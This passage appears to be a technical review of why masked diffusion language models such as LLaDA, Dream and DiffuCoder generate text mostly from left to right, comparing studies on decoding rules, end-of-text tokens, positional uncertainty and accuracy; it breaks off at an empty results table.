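Generation order is clearest in runs with one token per step and no blocks, where ties cannot occur and the decoding rule can choose any masked position. Gong and colleagues studied LLaDA, Dream and their own DiffuCoder, a seven-billion-parameter programming model converted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model generated 512 tokens in 512 steps with low-confidence remasking. Both kinds of AR-ness were closer to 1 than to 0, but a significant fraction of tokens filled neither the leftmost mask nor the position after the previously generated token.

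The converted models followed a more left-to-right order than LLaDA. Gong and colleagues attribute this to dependencies inherited from autoregressive training. LLaDA also tends toward left-to-right order without having had such training, so inheritance cannot be the only cause. The comparison cannot show precisely how much inheritance contributes because the models also differ in their training data.

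Gong and colleagues also compared mathematics with code, using GSM8K and HumanEval. Global AR-ness was lower on average for code and varied more between answers. When writing code, the model often filled later parts of a function and left some early masks open until much later. Gong and colleagues liken this to a programmer jumping back and forth through a file, whereas a calculation usually has to proceed in sequence. The difference could also have other causes, because the mathematics prompts included eight worked examples and the code prompts none, and the converted model was Dream for mathematics but DiffuCoder for code. A single early gap can also change global AR-ness greatly, as the second invented order shows.

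DiffuCoder's AR-ness was relatively low after the first 65 billion training tokens and higher after 700 billion, when the model also did worse on programming tests. In the next two stages, training on higher-quality code and then instruction tuning, AR-ness was high after the first pass through the data and declined in later passes while scores improved. Reinforcement learning then lowered global AR-ness again. Lower AR-ness coincided with better scores in this one model, but the amount and quality of training data changed at the same time.

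Temperature affects generation order in a masked diffusion model, which it cannot do in an autoregressive model. When Gong and colleagues raised the temperature of Apple's *DiffuCoder* (2025) from 0.2 to 1.2, the model's AR-ness fell substantially. Under low-confidence remasking, part of this effect arises because a higher temperature produces more unlikely draws, and a position with an unlikely draw is remasked and filled later. The example code released with the model ranks positions by entropy instead. With that rule, a draw can affect the order only by changing the context for later steps, although temperature may also change the ranking directly if the code applies it before computing the entropies.

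In the newest measurements, Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) computed the Kendall distance for several decoding rules in the instruction-tuned LLaDA and Dream (*Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*). They used seven tasks in mathematics, programming, planning and puzzles, again with one token per step and no blocks. Much of the departure from left-to-right order involved end-of-text tokens, which confidence-based rules often fill in from the far end of the sequence. Berrayana and colleagues therefore skipped any position whose most likely token was end-of-text, unless that was true of every remaining mask. This generally brought the order closer to left to right. With this restriction, the confidence-based rules generally strayed furthest on Sudoku, where a cell depends on its row, column and box, and not especially on the cell before it.

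A low distance from left-to-right order doesn't always reflect confidence. Berrayana and colleagues also tested a rule called DOS, which uses attention, the weights that determine how much information a network draws from each position. DOS fills the mask that attends most to tokens already in place, on the theory that the tokens it depends on are then settled. When the rule used attention from the network's first layer, the distance rounded to 0.00 on every task, even Sudoku. The same two networks produced different orders under confidence-based rules, so a measured order reflects the rule as well as the network.

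### Confidence by position

Gong and colleagues plotted the model's confidence at every mask in the first step, before it had committed any tokens, and found an L-shaped curve, high just after the prompt and low further away.

*Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) reports a similar measurement for LLaDA with rows of up to 128 tokens, using four sets of 100 questions: simple ones, moderately hard mathematics, nonsense, and the arts and humanities. In all four, the average probability of the most likely token dropped steeply over the first 15 tokens. It rose again towards the end of the row, where end-of-text tokens are likely, and this rise began earlier when the model tended to give short answers. In between, the most likely token was often a comma or a common function word such as "and", so filling the whole row in one step could produce long runs of commas.

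The paper compares this decline with an upper bound. Suppose that once all the preceding tokens are in place, the likeliest next token always has probability ω₁ and the runner-up ω₂, and that different preceding tokens favour different next tokens. With every position after the prompt still masked, the top probability m at successive masks then satisfies

mₙ₊₁ ≤ ω₂ + (ω₁ − ω₂) · mₙ

The paper's parameters give ω₁ ≈ 0.70 and ω₂ ≈ 0.14. The bound drops from 0.70 at the first mask to 0.36 at the fifth and levels off at about 0.32. LLaDA's averages followed the same early decline and usually settled lower. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. They also leave out end-of-text tokens, so the bound doesn't rise again at the end.

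These curves describe the first step only, and the ranking of the remaining positions can change with every new token. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference*, measured how much it does change. At each step they ranked the remaining masks by current confidence. They then let the program continue at one token per step and recorded the order it followed. Overlap@K is the share of the first K positions in the ranking that were also among the next K positions filled. Park and colleagues computed the same figure for a ranking from left to right:

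| Model and task | Ranking | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | Confidence | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | Left to right | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| MMaDA, image captions | Confidence | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| MMaDA, image captions | Left to right | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The confidence ranking scores 1.00 at K = 1 because the program always fills the most confident position next. Only the other columns test how well the ranking predicts the order. In LLaDA, the eight most confident positions included about six and a half of the next eight to be filled, so new tokens change the ranking only moderately. The exact order was less stable. The top eight positions ended up 3.3 places from their predicted rank on average, and the top 16 ended up 5.6 places away. The ranking predicted the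 order less well in MMaDA, a diffusion model that handles both images and text.

At K = 1, the left-to-right rows also measure order, because they give the share of steps at which the next token filled the leftmost mask (global AR-ness@1). This share can be low even in a nearly left-to-right order if the model leaves a few early gaps, so LLaDA's value of 0.24 may not conflict with the strong left-to-right lean in Gong and colleagues' results. Within blocks of 128 tokens, LLaDA filled the leftmost mask about 15 places later than in left-to-right order. MMaDA filled it about 46 places later. Captions are short, so much of an MMaDA block probably consists of end-of-text tokens, which the model may have filled early.

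### LLaDA2-flash on 58 benchmarks

In the broadest study, Zhong and colleagues tested eight masked diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and analysed the generation order of one of them, LLaDA2-flash, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 model. This model was adapted from an autoregressive model and decodes in blocks, both of which favour a left-to-right order, so its results cannot represent models trained from scratch with a free choice of position.

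Block decoding alone can produce a high tau. Suppose a program writes 256 tokens in eight blocks of 32 and fills each block in random order. All pairs that span two blocks are concordant, and these make up 88 per cent of the total, so tau for the whole answer averages 0.88. Zhong and colleagues avoid this effect by computing tau within each block, but this also hides any tendency to jump further ahead. Longer blocks would not necessarily show what order LLaDA2-flash follows when less constrained, because they can make it much less accurate. Its GSM8K accuracy was 96.4 per cent with blocks of 32 and 96.1 per cent with blocks of 64, but 62.9 per cent with blocks of 128.

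Within blocks, tau was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code. Ties cannot inflate tau, so this is good evidence of a mostly left-to-right order. The result for code is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that code is less sequential than mathematics, because a jump from one part of a function to another may span more than 32 tokens.

Tau was lower for language understanding and for agentic tasks, in which a model must call software tools in a fixed format. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these tasks rely more on combining information from the whole context than on step-by-step derivation. Ties are a simpler explanation for at least some of the agentic result, since AFP was high for agentic tasks. Repetitive output, which they analysed separately, was the extreme case, with tau near zero and AFP five to seven times the normal level.

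The tokens that LLaDA2-flash most often committed together were newlines, punctuation, JSON delimiters, and mathematical or formatting symbols. These are easy to predict from context. In code, for example, a loop header determines the line break and indentation that follow, so the model can fill in both in the same step with little risk. AFP was also higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. In mathematics and knowledge questions, it rose from block to block in correct answers and stayed flat in incorrect ones. Zhong and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that uncertainty falls as the reasoning progresses.

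### Transitions and the end of the answer

Tau drops sharply at some points in the text, which the averages don't show. According to Zhong and colleagues, these drops usually occur at transitions, such as paragraph breaks, switches between code and a comment, or the boundary between a chain of reasoning and the final answer. In one puzzle where three footballers swap positions in turn, tau was lowest at the third swap, where two players' positions have to be updated at once. Zhong and colleagues argue that the model places markers of the transition first and uses them to plan the next passage.

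Their descriptions of several other low points also mention unusually high parallelism. Transitions are full of line breaks, option letters and stock phrases, which LLaDA2-flash often commits together. Filling such a passage from left to right in large groups would also lower tau. The same ambiguity affects code, where tau is lower at the beginning and end of an answer than in the middle. Parallelism is highest at the beginning, where programs tend to contain boilerplate.

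In every domain, tau also fell in the final block. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as the model placing the end-of-text token first and then filling in the text before it. Berrayana and colleagues' observations of end-of-text tokens in LLaDA and Dream make this plausible, but the drop alone doesn't establish it. Suppose a final block of 32 positions has eight tokens of text followed by 24 end-of-text tokens, and the program commits all 24 in one step and the text one token at a time, from left to right. If the end-of-text tokens come first, tau is −0.33. If they come last, tau is only 0.44, because 276 of the 496 pairs are ties. Both values are well below 0.8, and only the sign distinguishes the two orders. If the calculation included just one end-of-text token, ties would matter much less.

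### Order by part of speech

Zhong and colleagues also examined which kinds of word LLaDA2-flash fills first. They labelled about 69 million tokens from the knowledge benchmarks by part of speech and calculated an average "local step" for each class:

| Part of speech | Average local step |
|---|---|
| Interjections | 2.34 |
| Numbers | 3.30 |
| Proper nouns | 3.61 |
| Symbols | 3.80 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 4.54 |
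| Punctuation | 4.56 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.79 |
| Nouns | 4.80 |
| Pronouns | 4.82 |
| Determiners | 5.26 |
| Adverbs | 5.44 |
| Verbs | 5.60 |
| Prepositions and postpositions | 6.07 |
| Adjectives | 6.29 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model builds a structural backbone first and adds details later. The two ends of the table fit this account, since numbers and names come early and adjectives come late. The middle fits less well, because punctuation precedes nouns by only a quarter of a step, and main verbs, which most grammarians would count as part of the backbone, come after adverbs.

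It is also unclear what the figures measure. The paper's main text calls them average decoding steps, but the caption defines a local step as the token's position within its block, counted from one. If the caption is right, the table shows where each kind of word stands in the text and contains no information about the order in which tokens are filled in. The values fit decoding steps better. They average about 4.6, which is plausible for a program that fills a block in roughly ten steps, whereas positions in a full block of 32 tokens average 16.5.

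Even when read as decoding steps, the figures mix the effect of word class with that of position. In a mostly left-to-right order, any word class that tends to appear near the start of a block will have a low average. Interjections often open sentences, and numbers often open list items. Separating the two effects would require comparing words of different classes at the same position in a block.

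### Why a record of the order cannot settle causes

A left-to-right order can come from the structure of language, from weights inherited from an autoregressive model, from short blocks, or from a decoding rule that favors positions close to existing text. All four are present in LLaDA2-flash, so records of normal runs cannot show how much each contributes to the order.

Correlations between order and accuracy are similarly hard to interpret. Correct answers may have a higher AFP because confident parallel decoding works well, but easy questions would produce the same pattern by making the model both more confident and more often right. Transition markers may likewise be filled early because they are easy to predict, even if they do not serve as a plan. Researchers could test whether later tokens depend on a marker by changing it and rerunning the rest of the generation.

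A summary such as tau can also miss the part of the order that matters. In an answer of 256 tokens, moving one token ahead of ten others changes tau by less than 0.001. Berrayana and colleagues describe a GSM8K problem about the price of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes, in which top-probability selection committed the results of multiplications before the numbers being multiplied. It produced 49 and 67 instead of 49.50 and 67.50, and a total of $242 instead of $243. The log of that run isn't enough to tell whether the early commitments caused the wrong total, so Berrayana and colleagues repeated the run with the same model and rule, but required that no result precede its operands. The answer was then correct.

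## Experiments on why models fall back to left-to-right order

Masked diffusion models can fill any position, yet with confidence-based decoding they mostly work from left to right. Researchers have proposed several explanations. The model may learn a natural order from its training text. Its predictions may be most certain next to existing text, which at the start is only the prompt on the left. It may also be able to predict what the answer should contain but not exactly where each piece belongs. These explanations can all be true at once, but they imply different results when an experimenter changes the training data, puts text at the right end of the sequence, or lets tokens move after the model has written them.

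### The order of the training text

In the notes to their code release, *ml diffucoder*, Gong and colleagues put the left-to-right bias down to the nature of text. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, tried to measure this property in the training data. They cut each text into N segments and used a separate autoregressive model to score every segment twice, with and without the segments before it. The prompt x was visible both times. The average difference is the sequential dependence, or SeqDep:

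SeqDep = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ₌₂ [ log p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) − log p(sₙ | x) ]

A score near zero means the segments are independent given the prompt, so a model could write them all at once. Li and colleagues found high scores in FineWeb, a collection of web pages for pretraining, and in OpenR1-Math, a set of long worked solutions. In the worked solutions, later steps depended more on what came before.

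These scores show that the parts of a text depend on one another, but not that the dependence has a direction. By the chain rule, the sum equals the log-probability of the whole text minus the log-probabilities of its separate segments, so with an exact scorer, SeqDep would be the same if the segments were taken in reverse. Xue and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of direction, because their small models learned left-to-right order much faster than a fixed shuffled order.

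Li and colleagues also tested the effect of training data by training LLaDA and Dream further on OpenR1-Math. LLaDA then filled the leftmost mask at 81 per cent of steps, up from 73 per cent, and Dream did so at 93 per cent, up from 92. This suggests that training on sequential text strengthens the left-to-right tendency. However, the experiment didn't include equally long training on other text for comparison, and LLaDA generated in blocks both before and after this training, which imposed part of the order.

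They then tried the opposite, fine-tuning both models on about 103,000 examples. Each example contained several independent solutions to the same problem, followed by a summary with the answer. At each step, their decoding rule filled in some tokens in every solution. The control models learned from the same solutions in the usual serial format. On GSM8K at four tokens per step, Dream solved 60.9 per cent of problems after parallel training and 46.5 per cent after serial training.

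The retrained Dream wrote its solutions side by side because the decoding rule forced it to. With its ordinary confidence rule, it still scored 57.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from the training. That comparison covers only accuracy, and finding out whether parallel data had weakened the left-to-right tendency would require measuring generation order. The format also helps because the model can choose among several solutions when it writes the summary. At one token per step and with the same total length, Dream scored 75.4 per cent with one solution and 83.6 per cent with three.

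*From Interface to Inference* (Seunggeun Kim et al., 2026) argues that the data explanation doesn't readily cover code. Programmers often move between a program's outline and its details, and there is often no single natural order in which to write a Python program, yet models still write one almost from left to right. The objection has some force, but the training data contains finished programs, not records of how people wrote them. In a finished program, a variable usually receives its value before any line uses it.

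### Certainty next to existing text

In *Early Decisions Matter*, Jiyeon Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the instruction-tuned LLaDA without block decoding. They let it fill 256 masked positions in any order, two per step, always taking the most probable tokens. On GSM8K, LLaDA filled the last position first and then worked backwards towards the prompt. With block decoding, the same model worked from left to right.

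They attribute both orders to proximity bias. Once the decoder commits a token, the predictions around it become more certain, so the next tokens tend to go there. Their plots of the top probability at each position show certainty spreading outwards from the filled areas. In ordinary use, the prompt is on the left and block decoding prevents the model from filling the far end of the sequence early, so proximity bias would produce a left-to-right order even in a network with no preference for either direction.

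The reversal is strong evidence against training order as the only cause, since the weights and training data were the same in both runs. It is weaker evidence about ordinary words, because an average of 144.6 of the 256 positions held end-of-text tokens, which are padding. LLaDA learned from padded answers that these tokens come in long runs, so one in the last position makes another just before it very likely. At eight tokens per step, the model placed some of the first tokens next to the prompt and could also fill in positions outwards from there. The number of end-of-text tokens fell to 99.

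Dream also began with end-of-text tokens in this experiment, although Li and colleagues found that it generated text almost strictly from left to right. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the first thing to check would be the number of end-of-text tokens in each test.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* that LLaDA, generating one token per step, filled both ends of the sequence early and then moved towards the middle. They argue that once the tokens at the two ends are filled, the attention mechanism's bias towards nearby positions raises the model's confidence in the positions next to them. Runs of end-of-text tokens can't fully explain the pattern, because the filling also moved inwards from the start of the sequence.

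One possible source of proximity bias is a more general reliance on nearby context. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that masked diffusion models answered a question with a masked answer best when the relevant information was close to it, wherever the question was placed in the prompt. The paper suggests that the factor 1/t in the training loss contributes to this, because it gives more weight to passages with few masks, where the neighbouring words are usually enough to predict the missing ones. Dream's loss also gives more weight to masks close to visible tokens. But neighbouring words are also the most informative ones in ordinary text, so a network trained with a different loss weighting might well have the same bias.

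*Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that tokens generated far from the input often become irrelevant or repetitive. A confidence rule that fills positions close to existing text avoids some of these errors.

If each token makes the model more likely to fill nearby positions next, the first few positions should affect the rest of the answer. To test this, Jiyeon Kim and colleagues generated 256 answers to each GSM8K problem, with different random positions in the first step and greedy decoding afterwards. They kept the first four steps of up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect answers per problem, and regenerated the rest of each answer eight times at a positive temperature. The new answers were correct 69.1 per cent of the time when the first four steps came from a correct answer and 36.1 per cent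 when they came from an incorrect one.

Some of this gap may reflect problem difficulty, since an easy problem supplies more correct openings than a hard one. Four steps also fix 32 tokens, so the openings differ in content as well as position. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) reports a test that changed only the ordering rule, for a tenth of the run at a time. The rest of the run followed an order calculated using the correct answer. Changes in the early steps generally reduced accuracy more than changes in the late ones.

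### The programs that confidence rules produce

Small departures from left-to-right order might not affect the result. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) reports larger ones. It describes a model that sometimes outlines a program first, sometimes works from left to right, and sometimes switches between parts. Seunggeun Kim and colleagues tested whether this freedom leads to different programs.

They used several versions of Dream and DiffuCoder, along with Dream-Coder and LLaDA, on programming problems. Apart from a later test with a learned rule, the procedure was as follows:

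1. For each problem, generate one program with each of three confidence rules: top probability, top-two margin and lowest entropy.
2. Generate 32 programs with left-to-right decoding as a reference set, and 32 in random order as a baseline. All runs use the same network and a temperature of 0.2.
3. Convert every program into an abstract syntax tree, whose nodes are its functions, loops, assignments and other parts. Replace the names of variables and functions with standard placeholders, so that the choice of name doesn't matter.
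4. Compare each program with the reference set and keep the similarity to the closest match.

The similarity of two trees T and T′ is

1 − (number of edits needed to turn T into T′) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

where an edit inserts, deletes or relabels one node. If two programs have 20 nodes each and differ only in a plus sign that became a minus sign, their similarity is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95.

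These are the average similarities to the closest left-to-right program when both programs passed the tests:

| Model | Benchmark | Top probability | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, base | HumanEval | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | HumanEval | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| DiffuCoder, instruction-tuned | HumanEval | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| DiffuCoder, after reinforcement learning | HumanEval | 0.98 | 0.79 |
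| Dream-Coder, instruction-tuned | LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The other two confidence rules scored about the same or higher. On LiveCodeBench, Dream-Coder wrote identical programs with all three rules. The lower scores for random order show that the problems have correct solutions with other structures, which the confidence rules rarely produce.

However, the experiment compares finished programs, not the orders in which the models wrote them. An ideal network would produce the same distribution of programs in any order, so a close match doesn't prove that the model worked from left to right. The scores also lack a natural ceiling, which could be estimated by comparing each left-to-right program with the other 31 to see how much programs vary when the order stays the same. The experiment does show that letting the confidence rules choose the order seldom leads to a very different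 program.

### Uncertainty about where a token belongs

Seunggeun Kim and colleagues attribute this result to what they call positional uncertainty. Suppose a function has to search a list and return "False" if it finds nothing. The network may predict early on that the function needs a "return" after the loop. But the loop could take 20 tokens or 30, and in a fixed row of masks each length puts "return" at a different position. The network therefore has to spread the probability of "return" over many positions, even when it predicts with high confidence that the token will appear.

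They define two quantities for a token v. The aggregate mass adds up its probability over all masked positions, and the localisation score is the largest share of that mass at any one position:

m(v) = Σᵢ p(xᵢ = v | visible tokens)

LOC(v) = maxᵢ p(xᵢ = v | visible tokens) / m(v)

In this invented example, position 5 comes directly after the existing text, and "return" could go in any of three later places:

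| Token | Position 5 | Position 18 | Position 22 | Position 26 | Aggregate mass | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local continuation | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| "return" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The network gives "return" more total probability when summed over positions, but top-probability selection compares individual positions, so it chooses the local continuation. Position 6 is then likely to be the easiest to predict, and the pattern repeats until the text reaches the "return". Positional uncertainty could therefore be one cause of proximity bias, since the network can best predict which token belongs at a position when that position is right beside existing text.

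To look for this pattern in real models, Seunggeun Kim and colleagues compared the tokens the program committed with the two tokens that had the largest aggregate mass at each step they examined. Many of the high-mass tokens had low localisation, while the committed tokens tended to have less mass and higher localisation. The pattern appeared in Dream, DiffuCoder and LLaDA, and in DiffuCoder it lasted through much of the run.

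However, low localisation doesn't always mean that the network is uncertain about a token's position. Aggregate mass is the expected number of times a token will appear among the masked positions, so it can be greater than one. If the network were certain of a line break at each of three positions, the mass would be 3 and the localisation 0.33, the same as for "return". Line breaks, brackets and other frequent tokens may account for many of the high-mass points. The contrast with committed tokens also comes partly from the confidence rule, which selects tokens with a high probability at one position. The plots are consistent with positional uncertainty, but they don't show that it causes the left-to-right order.

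A better decoding rule might overcome the problem without a new kind of model. Seunggeun Kim and colleagues tested one learned rule, from dUltra, which adds a position-choosing component to LLaDA and trains it by reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, correct programs from the learned rule were the most like left-to-right output, with a similarity of 0.97 to the closest left-to-right program, compared with 0.93 for top-probability selection and 0.86 for random order. But dUltra was trained for fast and accurate parallel decoding, not for new program structures, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested every way of learning a rule.

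### Inserting masks with FlexMDM

If the fixed row is the problem, a model that can insert new masks between existing tokens should be less tied to left-to-right order. It could write "return False" just below the first line of a function, then insert masks between them for the loop, which would move the "return" down without changing it.

FlexMDM works this way. Its training deletes some tokens and masks others, and the network learns to predict the masked tokens and how many tokens are missing from each gap. During generation, the program alternates between filling masks and inserting new ones, drawing the number of new masks at random around the network's prediction. Seunggeun Kim and colleagues built a seven-billion-parameter version by training Dream-Coder further on about 2.6 million Python examples.

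They used the syntax tree to measure how the model moved around a program. Each measure applies to a part of the program that contains several blocks, such as a function with two loops:

- Coverage before commitment is the share of the blocks that the model has started by the time it finishes the first one.
- Return to unfinished blocks is the share of the blocks that the model leaves unfinished while it writes in another block.
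- Open-block width is the largest share of the blocks that are unfinished at the same time, counting only those that the model has started.

Suppose that a function has two blocks, A and B, of two tokens each. The measures would be:

| Order of filling | Coverage | Return | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A1, B1, A2, B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B1, B2, A1, A2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

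The first and last rows are the same, so these measures detect switching between blocks but not the direction of writing. FlexMDM scored much higher than Dream-Coder on all of them. At branching points in HumanEval programs, the return measure was about 0.07 for Dream-Coder and 0.62 for FlexMDM. Excluding the test code that FlexMDM sometimes added after its answer, its score was 0.47. When FlexMDM returned to a block, it usually did so more than once.

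The effect on correctness was mixed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, here in per cent:

| Benchmark | FlexMDM, Pass@1 | Dream-Coder, Pass@1 | FlexMDM, Pass@16 | Dream-Coder, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 50.7 | **58.7** | **92.1** | 90.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 46.6 | **53.9** | **87.8** | 85.4 |
| MBPP | **64.7** | 64.5 | 91.3 | **92.9** |
| MBPP+ | **55.0** | 54.0 | 80.7 | **82.0** |

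On HumanEval, FlexMDM scored eight points below Dream-Coder with one attempt and led by only two of the 164 problems with 16 attempts. On MBPP, its small lead with one attempt depends on a setting that makes the placement of new masks less random. Seunggeun Kim and colleagues chose this setting separately for each benchmark, and with the default, FlexMDM scored 62.2 per cent, below Dream-Coder. The models' sources of variation also differ, as Dream-Coder sampled tokens at temperature 1.0, while FlexMDM sampled them at 0.1 and got most of its variation from insertions.

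### Choosing whole lines with LatentMDM

LatentMDM keeps a fixed row but makes each place in it hold a whole line of code. The model then has to decide which line to write next, not the exact position of every token. One generation step works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each finished line into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A masked diffusion network reads the prompt and these vectors and predicts a vector for every missing line.
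3. A small autoregressive decoder drafts each missing line from its vector, token by token.
4. The program commits the draft with the highest average log-probability per token and discards the others.

Seunggeun Kim and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model from scratch on TinyGSM, a collection of word problems with solutions in Python, and tested it on GSM8K. In repeated sampling, it beat versions of itself that chose lines from left to right or at random by more than 6 points. It also beat an autoregressive model of the same size by 5.5 points when both had the same time.

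The cleanest comparison in the paper is between variants that use the same network and differ only in how they choose lines. When the decoder samples its drafts, however, choosing the most probable draft also filters out unlikely lines, just as low-confidence remasking filters out unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding removes this filtering. Under it, the confidence rule scored 45.5 per cent, left-to-right order 41.3 and random order 40.3, so about four points of the advantage over left-to-right order are due to order alone. At two lines per step, the confidence rule scored 33.8 per cent and random order 33.1, so its advantage over random order nearly disappeared.

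### Separating positional uncertainty from other causes

LatentMDM shows that a model can benefit from choosing its own order when it generates whole lines at a time. This doesn't establish why token-level models stay close to left-to-right order, because LatentMDM also has a different architecture and writes each line autoregressively. Seunggeun Kim and colleagues point out that LatentMDM commits many tokens with high mass and low localisation, which ordinary models leave masked, but any model that commits a whole line has to commit every token in it, however poorly localised.

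The FlexMDM result has more possible causes. Compared with Dream-Coder, FlexMDM had extra training on Python, a different loss and a random process that opened gaps throughout the text. Any of these could have increased the switching between blocks. A version of Dream-Coder with the same extra training but no insertions would show how much the data contributed. Proximity bias also predicts the FlexMDM result, because early insertions scatter tokens across the program and give the model many places to continue from.

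Sudoku offers some independent support for the positional uncertainty explanation. Every digit has a known place in the grid, so the network only has to work out which digit goes there, and Berrayana and colleagues found that confidence rules generally strayed furthest from left-to-right order on this task. But Sudoku also lacks the sequential structure of prose, so the data explanation predicts the same result. A cleaner test would be to train matched models on the same programs, one with the ordinary layout and one with every line padded to a fixed length. The padding would make the start of each line predictable without changing the order of the code. If positional uncertainty is the main cause, the model trained on padded programs should stray much further from left-to-right order.

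## Accuracy when only the order is changed

Under confidence rules, a masked diffusion model generates tokens in an order close to left-to-right, but it can still deviate. To test whether deviating improves its answers, researchers run the same trained network under several decoding rules and count the problems it solves with one attempt at each.

Each test in this section uses a fixed network and changes only the order in which it generates tokens. Comparing LLaDA with an autoregressive model can't isolate the effect of order, because the two also differ in training data, weights, attention and training loss. The tests commit one token per step to avoid errors from parallel decoding. Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *No Compute Left Behind*, found that LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.0 per cent at one token per step to 36.2 per cent at two, with the same confidence rule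 and blocks of 32 tokens.

A fixed-model test shows only which order suits a network trained on random masks. A network trained for one particular order might do better.

### Left-to-right decoding against confidence rules

Horvitz and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned LLaDA and Dream with rows of 128 masks, or 32 for Sudoku. Their confidence rule filled the position with the lowest entropy, either anywhere in the row or within blocks, and always with the likeliest token. These are the accuracies in per cent, with LLaDA first and Dream second:

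| Order | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 76.0 / 75.0 | 29.4 / 29.2 | 15.2 / **53.7** | 36.1 / 17.3 |
| Confidence, blocks of 8 | 77.0 / 75.7 | **33.4** / **29.6** | **16.5** / 51.8 | 38.7 / 44.5 |
| Confidence, blocks of 32 | **78.0** / **75.8** | 32.4 / 28.2 | 15.2 / 48.2 | **47.6** / **61.3** |
| Confidence, blocks of 64 | 74.1 / 57.7 | 30.0 / 28.2 | 14.6 / 47.6 | – |
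| Confidence, no blocks | 53.4 / 34.1 | 12.0 / 20.6 | 11.0 / 32.9 | **47.6** / **61.3** |

In mathematics, the best block length beat left-to-right decoding by 0.4 to 4 points. This comparison slightly favours the confidence rule, because it takes the best of several block lengths after the scores are known. On HumanEval, left-to-right decoding was best for Dream, while LLaDA's best setting solved only two more of the 164 problems than left-to-right decoding did. Sudoku was the only task where free order clearly helped.

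Some of the small differences are probably noise. When Horvitz and colleagues analysed 500 of the GSM8K problems separately, LLaDA scored 79.0 per cent from left to right and 76.8 per cent with blocks of 32, the reverse of the result on the full set. The two orders were also fairly similar. With blocks of 32, both models filled the leftmost mask at about half of the steps that produced text, and the position they filled was on average about three positions from the leftmost mask.

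### End-of-text tokens and position bias

Without blocks, the confidence rule scored 22.5 points below left-to-right decoding on GSM8K with LLaDA and 40.9 points below with Dream. The records of the 500 problems suggest that much of this loss came from end-of-text tokens:

| Model and order | Accuracy | Leftmost mask filled | Tokens of text | Step at which the answer appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
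| LLaDA, blocks of 32 | 76.8% | 47.1% | 112.3 | 82.8 |
| LLaDA, no blocks | 53.4% | 40.8% | 75.0 | 16.9 |
| Dream, blocks of 32 | 77.6% | 52.1% | 103.1 | 76.3 |
| Dream, no blocks | 34.2% | 73.1% | 24.3 | 18.7 |

Without blocks, Dream filled most of the row with end-of-text tokens, leaving little room for reasoning. It filled the leftmost mask more often than it did with blocks, so writing words in a less left-to-right order can't explain its low score. LLaDA's results on HumanEval also fit the explanation that too little room for reasoning lowers accuracy. Even without blocks, LLaDA wrote 124 tokens of text there, and its accuracy was only about four points below left-to-right decoding.

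The decoding rule can also correct for position bias. Huang and colleagues, who found that LLaDA fills both ends of the row early, call this tendency a rigid boundary bias and describe a second bias towards trivial tokens. Their method, UNCODE, first released as PC-Sampler, adjusts the unmasking schedule during generation to counter both. Block decoding is a cruder correction. With LLaDA, going from no blocks to blocks of 32 raised GSM8K accuracy by 24.6 points. This gain is a rough measure of how much position bias lowers accuracy, although it also includes the effect of early end-of-text tokens.

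### Orders chosen with the correct answer

A confidence rule fails when the network is confident and wrong. *Where-to-Unmask* tests a rule that avoids this by using the correct solution, which makes it an oracle, a rule with information that no real system would have. If yᵢ is the correct token at masked position i, its score is

Gt-Margin(i) = p(yᵢ | visible tokens) − max p(v | visible tokens), over all v ≠ yᵢ

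where "Gt" stands for ground truth. The program goes to the position with the highest score and commits the network's likeliest token there, even if that token is wrong. A simpler oracle, Gt-Prob, uses only the first term. In this invented example, the two oracles and the ordinary top-two margin rule all choose different positions:

| Position | Correct token | Likeliest wrong token | Top-two margin | Gt-Prob | Gt-Margin |
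|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | **0.85** | 0.05 | −0.85 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | **0.45** | −0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.30** |

The top-two margin rule fills A and Gt-Prob fills B, both with a wrong token. Gt-Margin fills C correctly, and the new token may then improve the predictions at A and B.

The experiment used LLaDA and Dream, fine-tuned separately on each dataset, with one greedy token per step. The tasks included StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. These are the accuracies in per cent, again with LLaDA first:

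| Order | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
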